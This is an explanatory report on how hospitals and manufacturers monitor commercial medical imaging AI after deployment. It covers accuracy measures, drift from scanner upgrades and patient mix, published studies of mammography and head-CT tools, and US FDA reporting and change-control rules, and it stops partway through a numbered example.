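# Monitoring commercial medical imaging AI after deployment: methods, evidence and regulation

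## Imaging AI and why its accuracy can change after approval

Medical imaging AI is software that analyses X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms or ultrasound images and gives a result to the clinicians who interpret them. The result may be an alert, a mark on the image, an estimate of how likely disease is, or a measurement. Hospitals mostly buy these tools from commercial suppliers. A regulator has typically reviewed each tool once, before sale, using data from other hospitals. That review cannot show how the tool will perform on a particular hospital's scanners and patients, either at first or three years later. A hospital can find this out by checking the tool itself while using it, which is called post-deployment monitoring.

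### What the tools do and where they sit

US device regulations, published online in the eCFR, sort imaging software by function. They have separate categories for triage software, software that detects or diagnoses abnormalities, and software that makes measurements. These categories are a reasonable guide to the types of product on the market.

A triage tool checks each new scan for an urgent finding and alerts staff if it detects one, so that a radiologist reads that scan sooner. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) limits these tools to time-sensitive imaging in its *Product Classification* entry. FDA (2020) placed CuraRad-ICH, a tool for intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull), in this class. A detection tool marks where the suspected abnormality lies. DeepHealth's Chest XRay does this on chest radiographs, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray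 Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Diagnostic tools also characterise the finding, for example by estimating whether a lesion is likely to be cancer. Many products combine functions. DeepHealth's breast ultrasound software, for example, detects lesions, characterises them and drafts the report, according to Imaging Technology News' *AI-Powered Breast Ultrasound Receives FDA Clearance* (2026). Measurement tools return a number, such as the volume of a lung nodule, which clinicians compare from scan to scan when they decide on follow-up.

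The harm from an error depends on what the tool does. If a triage tool misses a bleed, the scan stays in the ordinary queue and a radiologist reads it later than they should. A wrong nodule volume can change the follow-up plan without anyone seeing an alert.

All of these tools work between the scanner and the radiologist. The scanner and its processing software produce the images, and the hospital's network stores them in an archive (the picture archiving and communication system, or PACS) and sends a copy to the AI tool. The tool's output then goes to the radiologist, by a route that varies between tools. *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a single chest CT for which one tool writes its findings into the archive, another posts a score in its own worklist and a third requires a separate login, each with its own definition of "urgent". *Operationalizing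 Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) notes that suppliers typically deliver commercial products as closed systems, without giving hospitals access to training data or internal parameters. A hospital therefore has to judge a tool from the images that go in, the results that come out and whatever it can learn about the patient.

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counted 1,230 of them (76%) under radiology and 154 under cardiovascular, the second-largest group. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) found an average of 2 authorisations a year up to 2015 and 264 a year from 2023 to 2025. Radiology's share peaked at 85.5% in 2020–2022 and has since fallen to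 77.5%.

These figures do not show how many diagnostic tools are in use. Lee and Youn counted authorisations, so a product appears again if an updated version had its own submission. The list also includes software that does not diagnose, such as GE HealthCare's tools for automatic patient positioning and image reconstruction (AuntMinnie, *GE HealthCare again tops FDA AI device list*). The FDA compiles the list largely by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries. It says the list is not comprehensive, as IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) also notes. Many authorised tools may have few users, since Fang and colleagues describe clinical adoption as slow.

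Most of these products are locked models, meaning that the manufacturer fixes the software's parameters after training and the software does not learn from the hospital's own cases. Few products on sale evolve and learn over time, although Mesko writes that AI devices can. A manufacturer that wants to change its model normally issues a new version. Some manufacturers now agree specified changes with the FDA in advance, in a predetermined change control plan, but according to IntuitionLabs only 10.2% of 2025 clearances (30 of 295) had one. The software therefore stays the same between updates while the scanners, patients and staff around it change.

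### The example hospital

An invented hospital, "the example hospital", performs 1,000 head CT scans a month and runs a triage tool on all of them to find bleeding inside the skull. In an ordinary month, 50 scans show a bleed.

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the scan | 45 | 57 | 102 |
| Tool does not flag it | 5 | 893 | 898 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag, here 893 of 950, or 94%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 45 of 102, or 44%. The flag rate is the share of all examinations that the tool flags, here 10.2%.

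A single "accuracy" percentage would be a poor substitute for these measures. The tool is right on 938 of the 1,000 scans (93.8%), but software that never flagged anything would be right on 950 (95%).

The tool calculates a score for every scan and flags the scans that score above a set value, called the operating point. Changing this value reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With a lower operating point, the example hospital might catch 47 of its 50 bleeds, but its false flags would rise from 57 to 95. A manufacturer's published sensitivity and specificity therefore describe the tool at one operating point, and a hospital needs to use the same one when it compares its own results with them.

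The table also depends on knowing which 50 patients were bleeding. Hospitals determine this from a reference standard, the evidence they treat as the truth about a case. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists, the UK's professional body for the specialty, prefers pathology results or the patient's final outcome, but accepts the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging where those are lacking. The choice of standard affects the tool's measured accuracy. Suppose the radiologists' reports missed 3 of the 45 bleeds that the tool flagged. A hospital using these reports as its standard would record 42 true flags and 60 false ones, and would understate the tool's positive predictive value at 41%.

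Now suppose that in a later month only 20 of the 1,000 scans show a bleed. The tool is the same, with the same sensitivity and specificity. It flags 18 of the 20 bleeds, and it also flags 6% of the 980 other scans, which is about 59. Positive predictive value falls to 18 in 77, or about 23%. The general formula is:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

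Prevalence, the share of scans that show the condition, falls from 5% in the first month to 2% in the second. True flags fall in proportion to the bleeds, but false flags hardly change because they come from the much larger group of scans without a bleed. The radiologist therefore sees about 3.3 false flags for each real bleed, up from about 1.3. With more than three in four alerts now false, the radiologist might well wrongly conclude that the tool has broken.

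Prevalence matters in the same way for warnings that a hospital adds to a tool. Fang and colleagues ran five independent models alongside a brain-bleed detector, on nearly 3,000 studies, and used disagreement among them as a sign that the detector might be wrong. Warnings about positive results improved accuracy at every prevalence tested. Warnings about negative results brought modest gains where bleeds were common, but where they were rare, the false alarms often outweighed the benefit.

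The arithmetic for the quiet month assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes, but they may not. If bleeds make up a smaller share of scans because doctors have begun to scan patients with milder symptoms, the bleeds may also be smaller and harder to find, which would lower sensitivity too.

### Worse from the start, or worse over time

Suppose the example hospital's tool had 95% sensitivity in its approval study, and an audit two years after installation finds 90%. The tool may have had 90% sensitivity at this hospital from the first day, or it may have started at 95% and declined. The hospital can't tell which happened from the audit and the approval study alone. It also needs its own measurement from when the tool was installed. Each measurement must include enough cases, because with 50 bleeds a month, one more miss lowers that month's measured sensitivity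 by two percentage points.

Some tools will probably fall short locally from the outset. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Most of the studies he found (62%) were observational, with small and homogeneous groups of patients. These findings don't measure accuracy at any one hospital, but a result from a narrow group is a weak basis for predicting performance in a different one. The problem is clearest for children, because a tool trained mainly on adults may do badly on them from the day it is installed. The Royal College of Radiologists cites research in which suitability for children was unclear for 41% of devices. The FDA also cited variable device performance when it refused in April 2026 to exempt some radiology AI from premarket review, according to Becker's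 Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A tool that never performed well enough locally needs a different operating point, a narrower use or a replacement. If a tool has become worse, the tool or the conditions in which it is used have probably changed, and the hospital can look for the cause.

### What changes around a fixed tool

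A tool's accuracy can change because the images change. A new scanner, or new software on an old one, can alter contrast, noise and sharpness enough to shift the tool's scores, even when a radiologist barely notices the difference. An operating point that suited the old images may be wrong for the new ones. The Royal College of Radiologists describes, for example, a breast-screening site where a routine mammography software upgrade tripled the AI tool's recall rate. Changing the scanning protocol has similar effects. If the example hospital moves to thicker image slices or a lower radiation dose, small bleeds may become harder to distinguish from their surroundings.

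The mix of patients can also change, for example when a hospital opens a trauma centre, takes over a neighbour's emergency work or begins to receive more elderly patients. Some cases are harder for the tool, such as patients with old strokes or recent surgery, whose scans may contain features that resemble a fresh bleed. Prevalence can change with the mix or independently of it. A new referral rule that sends more people with minor head injuries for CT would lower prevalence and, as in the quiet month, reduce positive predictive value, even if the tool performed as well as before on every type of case.

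Updates can also change a tool's accuracy. A locked model stays the same until the manufacturer replaces it, but the new version may be better on average yet worse for some findings, or may measure differently. The Royal College reports that after one update to a lung nodule tool, the old and new versions disagreed about the number of nodules in 80% of the scans a hospital compared.

Broken data feeds are easy to overlook. Suppose someone at the example hospital renames a scan type on one machine, and the routing software stops sending that machine's images to the tool. If 200 of the 1,000 monthly scans go missing, and bleeds are spread evenly, the tool receives only 40 of the 50 bleeds and flags 36. On the scans it receives, sensitivity is still 90% and positive predictive value is still 44%, but the tool now catches only 72% of the hospital's bleeds (36 of 50). An audit of only the scans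 the tool processed would not detect this drop.

The last cause is a change in how staff use the tool. They may start using it on patients it was not designed for, or come to rely on it more than they did at first. The Royal College gives a hypothetical case that combines both. A child with a brain bleed has a CT scan at a hospital whose triage tool covers only adults. The radiographer notices the abnormality but does not alert anyone, assuming the tool will, and the report arrives several hours late. The software has not changed, and it may still be highly accurate on adults.

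### Drift, degradation and who watches for them

Drift is a change over time in the images, the patients or their relation to disease that can alter a tool's performance. The relation to disease changes when the same appearance on a scan comes to mean something different, for instance because clinicians revise what they count as a significant bleed. Degradation is a measured fall in performance. Either can occur without the other. If the example hospital replaces a scanner and the tool still finds 45 of 50 bleeds with 57 false flags, drift has occurred without degradation. A faulty update that cuts the tool's sensitivity to 80% while images and patients stay the same causes degradation without drift.

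The quiet month is harder to classify. Sensitivity and specificity did not change, but positive predictive value nearly halved, which the staff who answer the alerts will notice. A hospital that reports degradation should therefore name the measure that fell and check prevalence before attributing the fall to the software. Published guidance uses these terms less precisely. The Royal College uses "drift" for both "population drift", which matches the sense used here, and drift in performance, which is closer to degradation.

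Manufacturers and hospitals are both responsible for detecting such changes. Post-market surveillance is the manufacturer's legal duty to follow its product once it is on sale. Post-deployment monitoring is the hospital's responsibility, and the Royal College's definition includes the working environment as well as the device. A manufacturer can compare many sites and may find a fault that would look like chance at any one of them. But it may not know that a hospital has changed its CT protocol, and it seldom has the pathology results or later scans that show whether a flag was right. The hospital has those records, but for far fewer patients. Fang and colleagues argue that individual institutions cannot be solely responsible for monitoring and that suppliers should be required to make it possible.

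The two terms are also easy to confuse. The Royal College of Radiologists distinguishes them in its main text but uses the title "post-market surveillance audit" for a worked example in which a hospital checks its own tool for detecting collapsed lungs.

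## How often tools in clinical use get worse

No published study appears to report how often commercial imaging AI gets worse in clinical use. Researchers have followed only a handful of products, most of them for mammography. In the clearest failure, performance dropped suddenly after an upgrade to the software on X-ray machines. Several other tools kept their performance or improved for as long as researchers followed them. None of these studies shows a slow decline, although few could have detected one.

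### The Scottish mammography upgrade

In 2023 researchers in Aberdeen published a test of Mia, a commercial tool from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on three years of mammograms (April 2016 to March 2019) from NHS Grampian's breast screening service in north-east Scotland. They used archived images, so the tool's output did not affect any woman's care. After exclusions they had 55,916 screens, including 450 with cancers that the service had found at screening and confirmed from tissue.

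A flag in breast screening is a recommendation to call the woman back for more tests, so studies report the flag rate as a recall rate. At the operating point Kheiron had set beforehand, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the service had recalled 5.0%. Mia's sensitivity was 97.3% and its specificity was 52.7%. Kheiron had not evaluated the tool on this model of machine, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, so this was a poor fit from the outset, not a decline in performance.

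The tool still ranked the images well. Its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) was 0.95, so a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer would score higher than a randomly chosen one without it 95% of the time. AUC does not depend on the operating point, so when a tool has a high AUC and a very high recall rate, the operating point probably does not suit the site.

Kheiron calculated a new operating point from a sample of Grampian's own screens. The researchers then plotted recall by month and found a jump on four of the five machines. According to the data stored with each image, the jumps coincided with a change in the Hologic software from version 1.7 to 1.8, which reached the four machines at different times. Mia had not changed. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, kept the old software.

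| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, monthly recall rate | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader, monthly recall rate | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |
| First human reader, sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First human reader, specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |

Even between the highest rate before the upgrade (13.2%) and the lowest after it (23.8%), Mia's recall rate rose by 106 per 1,000 women. Screening found only about 8 cancers per 1,000, so nearly all the extra recalls must have been false alarms. Mia's specificity therefore fell sharply, while the human readers' results barely changed. The evidence that the upgrade caused the fall is strong, because recall rose on four machines at different times, each time with the upgrade. A change in the women attending would not produce that pattern.

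The remedy was a separate operating point for each software version. On Mia's scale of 0 to 1, the threshold for recall became 0.27 for mammograms taken with the old software and 0.43 for those taken with the new. The calibration data included few cancers from the upgraded machines, so the researchers gave Kheiron 35 more.

They then tested the two new operating points on 45,444 screens that Kheiron had not used for the original adjustment. Recall fell from 48.3% at the factory setting to 13.0%, or about 16,000 fewer recalls, and the number of cancers flagged fell from 298 to 277 out of 303. Mia still recalled more than twice as many women as the first human reader, who recalled 5.4% and flagged 261 of the cancers. Its recall rate also exceeded the UK limit of 9%, though that limit applies to a service with two readers and an arbitrator, not to a single reader.

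Those sensitivity figures cover only cancers that the screening service found. Mia also flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds after readers judged the mammogram normal.

The study covers one product, one service and one model of machine, and two of its authors worked for Kheiron. Local adjustment has since become part of installing the tool. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, published in March 2026, describes using a later version of Mia in the same region. Before live use, the team tuned and validated the tool's operating points on past screens from the same setting.

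### Other upgrades, to scanners and to the tools

Upgrades like Grampian's are routine. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected settings from 498 UK mammography systems between January 2023 and February 2024. There were seven models of system, and between two and seven versions of the workstation software were in use for each model. In one department's records for 26 Hologic systems from 2011 to 2024, between two and six versions were in use at the same time. Mackenzie and colleagues did not run an AI tool on the images, so the audit shows only how often a jump like Grampian's could occur.

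Limited evidence suggests that the scanner affects how often AI wrongly flags bleeding on head CT, but no study has compared results before and after a scanner change. Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025), in *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, examined 332,809 scans from 37 US practices that used Aidoc's bleed detector between December 2023 and May 2024. False positives were more likely on Philips scanners (odds ratio 6.97) and on images with artefacts (3.79). The reference standard was radiologists' review of 200 randomly selected cases, so the size of those ratios is uncertain. A hospital that changes its scanner supplier might see its false positives rise or fall.

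*The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* found that some research models for breast ultrasound still worked well with updated ultrasound software and others did not. The effect of an upgrade therefore seems to depend on the model as well as the machine.

Updates to the AI tool itself have mostly improved performance. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of Transpara, a commercial mammography tool, on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening exams from 2009 to 2018. AUC rose from 0.908 with version 1.7 to 0.928 with version 2.1, counting both screen-detected and interval cancers. Because both versions scored the same images, differences in patients or mammography machines could not explain the change.

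Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, with 10 meaning high risk. The newer version gave a 10 to 689 of the 737 screen-detected cancers, up from 642, while the share of all examinations scoring 10 rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%. Of the screen-detected cancers, 58 moved up to a score of 10 and 11 dropped below it. Among 200 interval cancers, 23 moved up to 10 and 24 dropped below it, so the total barely changed although nearly a quarter of the cases changed category. A hospital that flagged examinations scoring 10 would have flagged more cancers overall after the update, but would no longer have flagged some that the old version did.

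*Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography*, a news report on a 2025 study by Taib and colleagues, describes a smaller test that found less change. Two consecutive versions of Lunit's mammography tool analysed 600 cases from the UK scheme that tests human readers. AUC was 0.93 for the old version and 0.94 for the new one, a difference that was not statistically significant. These test sets are good for comparing versions quickly, but less good for predicting how many women a new version would recall, because they contain far more cancers than ordinary screening does.

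The longest series of updates comes from Moscow. In *Implementation of an artificial intelligence-based system for mammography* (August 2026), Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues followed Third Opinion Mammograms, a commercial tool, for 2 years and 5 months. They tested it seven times on a set of 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer confirmed from tissue. AUC rose from 0.83 in the first test to 0.92 in the last, but it fell to 0.78 in the second test and slipped from 0.89 to 0.87 between the fifth and sixth.

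Sensitivity fell more noticeably between the fifth and sixth tests, from 90% to 81%. With 50 cancers in the set, the drop amounts to four or five cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from 69% to 93%. The update may have made the tool worse at finding cancer, or the drop may be due to chance. Overall accuracy in the sixth test was also about 12% below the developer's figure, outside the 10% margin the Moscow team allowed. In the seventh test, after another update, accuracy was back within that margin.

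Vasilev and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the updates from changes in the images and workflow. Some of them worked for the developer, although according to the paper they took no part in the analysis. Still, the improvement over the whole period is large and hard to reconcile with a general rule that tools get worse with time.

### Changes in patient mix

Stroke imaging shows how far patient mix alone can move a tool's measured sensitivity. van Leeuwen, Becks and colleagues (2023), in *AI-support for the detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions*, followed a stroke tool for a year. It looks for blocked arteries on CT angiograms, which are scans of the blood vessels. Among 491 scans there were 81 blockages, and the tool found 69.1% of them. Its success depended heavily on the artery:

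| Site of the blockage | Found by the tool | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| First segment of the middle cerebral artery (M1) | 31 of 34 | 91% |
| Second segment of the same artery (M2) | 19 of 38 | 50% |
| Internal carotid artery | 6 of 9 | 67% |

Suppose that next year the hospital again sees 81 blockages, but 54 are in M1 and only 18 in M2. If the software's success rate at each site stayed the same, overall sensitivity would be about 79%, ten points higher than before. If the mix shifted toward M2 instead, measured sensitivity would fall, and the hospital might blame the software.

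Prevalence changed much faster during the COVID-19 pandemic. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray* followed a non-commercial COVID-19 model in 12 US hospitals. The share of X-rays that came from infected patients fell from 20.4% in the first week, in November 2020, to 4.8% between January and March 2021. Some of the drop may reflect a change in selection, because the later sample included only X-rays that had triggered the hospitals' decision support. The same drop in prevalence would cut the positive predictive value of the example hospital's bleed tool from about 79% to 43%.

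### Slow decline

The closest these studies come to evidence of slow change is an ambiguous result from London. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system at 12 screening sites in two services. The system ran in the background on 9,266 cases without affecting care. The team had chosen its operating point using images from 2016, seven years before the deployment in 2023.

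After about two weeks, the system was recalling 11.3% of women in one service and 12.3% in the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The team moved the operating point, and the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Its ranking of the images had not worsened, with a breast-level AUC of 0.98 on both the older and the newer screens. That comparison includes only cancers found at the screening visit, because the prospective study was too short to capture interval cancers.

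With only two sets of results, seven years apart, it is impossible to tell whether the change was gradual or sudden. Newer machines are one possible cause. In the older images, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a Hologic Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those imaged on the earlier Lorad Selenia. If the London services had replaced their older machines by 2023, that alone could explain much of the excess. In Grampian, where the machine was also a Selenia Dimensions, an unrelated tool called Mia recalled nearly half the women.

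### Tools that stayed stable

The largest study of stability covers 303,222 mammography examinations in 66 US clinical settings. In *Model Drift Analysis in Real-World Use of an AI Breast Cancer Screening*, Onieva, Louis and colleagues (2022) counted how many examinations a triage tool marked as suspicious each month from May 2021 to April 2022. At each of the tool's three possible operating points, the highest and lowest monthly flag rates differed by at most 1.5 percentage points.

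This is good evidence that the tool's output did not change much across the whole group. However, it comes from a conference abstract that the supplier publishes on its own website, and it has two other weaknesses. Onieva and colleagues measured flags, not accuracy, so a tool that began to miss cancers while raising more false alarms could have looked stable. They also pooled the sites, which would have hidden a failure on the scale of Grampian's at a single site. An average site contributed about 1 in 66 examinations, so if its flag rate had tripled from 10% to 30%, the pooled rate would have risen by only 0.3 percentage points.

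A tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, did slightly better in its second period of use. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT* reports that sensitivity rose from 84.6% to 90.9% and specificity from 94.3% to 96.7%. The paper suggests that the algorithm may have adapted to feedback, which a locked product would not do. Chance is a simpler explanation, because the tool analysed only 46 scans in the first period and 40 in the second, so one or two embolisms could account for the whole rise in sensitivity.

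The same study also counted scans that the tool failed to process, which many studies leave out. There were 13 of 59 (22%) in the first period and 6 of 46 (13%) in the second, and the sensitivity figures exclude them. The drop in unprocessed scans may have mattered more to patients than any change in the algorithm's accuracy, though these numbers are small too.

In Moscow, Vasilev and colleagues continued to monitor the mammography tool for nine months after it entered the city's insurance programme, covering 547,909 mammograms. Serious disagreements between the tool and the radiologists averaged 0.08% of examinations and never exceeded 0.18% in a month, so the tool's output was evidently stable. It is harder to say whether the tool was right, because an expert who reviewed the serious disagreements agreed with it in 32% of them on average and with the original radiologist in 50%.

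### Why there is no overall rate

A rate of degradation would need a defined group of installations, followed for a fixed time, with one measure of performance and one rule for what counts as a fall. The published studies are nowhere near this. Even those on mammography differ in almost every respect:

| Tool and source | Examinations | Reference standard | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
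| Mia, Grampian | 55,916 | None for the recall rate | Monthly recall 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% after scanner upgrade |
| Google, London (Kelly and colleagues) | 45,653, then 9,266 | Cancers found at the screening visit | AUC 0.98 | AUC 0.98 |
| Transpara, Norway (Larsen and colleagues) | 117,709, read twice | Cancers found at screening or before the next round | AUC 0.908 | AUC 0.928 after tool update |
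| Lunit, UK (*Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography*) | 600, read twice | Pathology | AUC 0.93 | AUC 0.94 after tool update |
| Third Opinion, Moscow (Vasilev and colleagues) | 100 per test | Tissue diagnosis | AUC 0.83 | AUC 0.92 after several updates |
| Triage tool, US (Onieva and colleagues) | 303,222 | None | Stable flag rate | Stable flag rate |

Whether a tool appears to have got worse can depend on the measure used. The AUC of Google's system did not change between 2016 and 2023, but by 2023 its recall rate at the original operating point made it unusable without adjustment.

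Measured sensitivity also depends on the reference standard. A study that counts only the cancers radiologists found at screening will give higher sensitivity than one that also counts interval cancers. Kelly and colleagues put their system's sensitivity at 91.3% when they counted only screen-detected cancers, and at 54.1% when they followed women for 39 months and included interval cancers and those found at the next screening round. A hospital that changed its reference standard between two audits could create the appearance of a very large fall in sensitivity or hide a real one.

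Few hospitals produce any monitoring figures. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a paper from September 2026, describes current monitoring as often manual, reactive and ad hoc, and dependent on informal feedback or occasional audits. Even Mayo Clinic, which has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into practice, has only recently increased its monitoring. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) note in *State of the AI* that there are few reports of practical experience. Longitudinal results seem even scarcer for fracture tools and commercial chest X-ray tools.

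Researchers have often collected the existing data to answer a different question. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* covers three tools for detecting intracranial hemorrhage in Moscow, which processed 439,542 head CTs between April 2022 and December 2024. The paper compares the tools using 3,409 scans that experts checked, but it pools the years, so its results don't show whether any tool declined. The checked samples also differed between tools, with signs of disease in 48% of the scans for one tool and in 21% and 26% for the other two.

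The published evidence also depends on who chooses to publish. Suppliers have a reason to report a year of stable performance and little reason to report a bad one. University researchers can publish a tripled recall rate more easily than another uneventful audit. A hospital that stops using a disappointing tool may publish nothing. Because these biases have opposing effects, we cannot tell whether degradation is more or less common than the literature suggests. Counts of product recalls and adverse events do not resolve this uncertainty, because they leave out installations where nobody checked the tool's performance.

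Sample size is the hardest problem to overcome. Suppose the sensitivity of the example hospital's bleed tool drops from 90% to 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital would need about 680 bleeds from before it and 680 from after it. At 50 bleeds a month, that is nearly 14 months of scans before the drop and another 14 after it.

Declines take longer to detect for rarer conditions. *Automated detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions using Viz.ai software* reports 220 blockages of the main target arteries among 3,851 patients in one year at a large stroke network. A network of that size would need about three years of data on each side of the comparison to detect the same five-point fall. Most of the "no change" results in the literature are therefore compatible with a modest decline, as are some of the apparent improvements.

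### Does medical AI inevitably decay?

Speakers and reviewers often present decline as normal for medical AI. In DI Europe's *AI after deployment*, a report from the 2026 European Congress of Radiology, the consultant Sergey Morozov describes "a drastic plummeting of the quality" when tools move from the laboratory to the clinic. He is describing a drop between the two settings, not a decline during clinical use. The same report covers a comparison of three lung nodule tools in 152 patients, which found very high rates of missed cancers in some subgroups. The comparison was a single measurement, so it cannot show that any of the tools had got worse.

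In *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) argue more broadly that medical AI can get worse over time, which they call "AI aging". Much of their evidence comes from models that predict outcomes from health records. In one study they cite, seven models for acute kidney injury ranked patients by risk about as well after nine years as before, but their calibration drifted, meaning that the predicted probabilities no longer matched how often the injury occurred. For example, the predicted risk might be 20% for a group of patients of whom 10% went on to have the injury.

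There is good reason to doubt that this applies directly to imaging. A health-record model depends on what staff order, code and write down, all of which changes with new guidelines, treatments and record systems. It also predicts events that doctors are trying to prevent, so better care can make its predictions wrong. A bleed detector looks for blood that is already on the scan, and a bleed in 2026 looks much like one in 2016 if the scanner and its settings are the same.

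The kidney models still ranked patients by risk, but their predicted risks no longer matched the actual risks. Google's system in London had a similar problem. It still ranked cancers above normal images, but it recalled far too many women at the old operating point. The cause was different, and a hospital can often correct this kind of problem by moving the operating point, without retraining the model.

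The claim that imaging tools inevitably get worse is too strong. A locked tool does not change on its own, and some products in the Moscow and Norwegian results improved with updates. Gradual declines still matter, though, and they are harder to detect than sudden changes. A tripled recall rate would be obvious on a monthly chart, even without a reference standard. But a tool that lost one point of sensitivity a year would take five years to fall from 90% to 85%, and the example hospital would need more than a year of confirmed bleeds at each end of that period to have a good chance of detecting the fall.

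## What United States rules require

No federal rule requires manufacturers or hospitals to routinely measure an imaging tool's accuracy after the FDA has cleared it. Manufacturers must deal with complaints, report serious harm and tell the FDA when they correct a product to reduce a risk to health. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. These duties begin only when someone notices a problem, and a slow fall in sensitivity may go unnoticed. The FDA recommends that manufacturers do more, but its recommendations are not binding.

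### Clearance, special controls and the quality system

US law divides medical devices into three classes. Most imaging AI is in class II, where the FDA adds "special controls" for each type of device because the general rules for all devices are not enough. Before selling a class II tool, a manufacturer must normally submit a premarket notification, called a 510(k) after the section of the law that requires it. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the manufacturer cannot sell the tool until the FDA finds it "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale. The FDA compares the two devices' intended use, technology and performance testing (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*).

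Special controls can include post-market surveillance and patient registries, so the FDA could make monitoring a condition of sale for a whole type of imaging AI. It has not done so for the main types. For triage software, the special controls require the manufacturer to test the tool before sale and to describe the results, the intended patients and the known limitations in the labelling. They do not require the manufacturer to repeat the test after sale on patients at the hospitals that bought the tool.

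Manufacturers must also run a quality system, a set of documented procedures for designing, checking and correcting their products. A new version of this rule took effect on 2 February 2026 and incorporates the international standard ISO 13485 (American College of Radiology, 2026). Industry groups argue that the standard already covers AI monitoring, citing its clauses on user feedback, complaints, faulty products and improvement (RAPS, *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*).

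Those clauses are binding, and FDA inspectors can check whether a company follows them. But the clauses don't specify which measure of accuracy to use, how many cases to collect or how often to collect them. One company might measure sensitivity at ten hospitals every quarter, while another mostly investigates complaints. The American College of Radiology asked the FDA to clarify how the rule applies to drift, retraining and differences in performance between sites.

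### Reports of harm, corrections and ordered studies

Part 803 of the FDA's regulations covers reports of harm, and Part 806 covers corrections and removals. The main duties are:

| Event | Manufacturer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Death that the device may have caused or contributed to | Reports to the FDA within 30 days | Reports to the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days |
| Serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to | Reports to the FDA within 30 days | Reports to the manufacturer within 10 working days, or to the FDA if it does not know the manufacturer |
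| Malfunction that would probably cause death or serious injury if it happened again | Reports to the FDA within 30 days | No duty to report |
| Correction or removal to reduce a risk to health | Reports to the FDA within 10 working days | No duty to report |

Manufacturers' deadline for reporting an event shortens to five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that user error counts as a possible cause. Hospitals that have reported a death or serious injury must also send the FDA an annual summary. The hospital rules extend to outpatient imaging centres but not to doctors' offices.

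Suppose the example hospital's tool misses a bleed, the scan waits four hours in the ordinary queue and the patient dies. The hospital must report the death if it has reason to think the missed alert contributed. If a radiologist instead happens to read the scan after ten minutes and the patient is unharmed, the hospital may report the miss but does not have to.

Whether a manufacturer must report a correction also depends on the risk to health. If it changes a tool's operating point because the tool has been missing dangerous bleeds, it must report the correction. It generally does not have to report a new version that only improves a safe product.

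The FDA can also order a manufacturer to carry out a surveillance study under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It can do this for a class II or III device whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, and for some implants and some devices used widely in children. An order could require the manufacturer to measure a device's accuracy in hospitals. It would apply only to the device it named, usually for no more than three years.

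A federal audit rule for mammography comes close to a routine monitoring duty. Every facility must follow up positive mammograms and compare the pathology results with the radiologist's findings. But the audit covers the radiologist's interpretation, so a facility can complete it without looking at what its AI tool flagged. The Joint Commission's guidance and the American College of Radiology's programmes deal with AI more directly, but they are not federal rules.

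### Predetermined change control plans

A manufacturer normally needs a new 510(k) before it releases a change that could significantly affect a tool's safety or effectiveness, unless a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) already covers the change. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. They are optional, but a manufacturer that uses one must follow it.

Suppose the maker of the example hospital's bleed tool has tested it on CT scanners from two companies and expects to add a third company's scanners later. The process would run as follows:

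1. In its 510(k), the manufacturer describes the planned change. It will retrain the model with scans from the third company's machines, and the tool's purpose, intended patients and type of output will stay the same.
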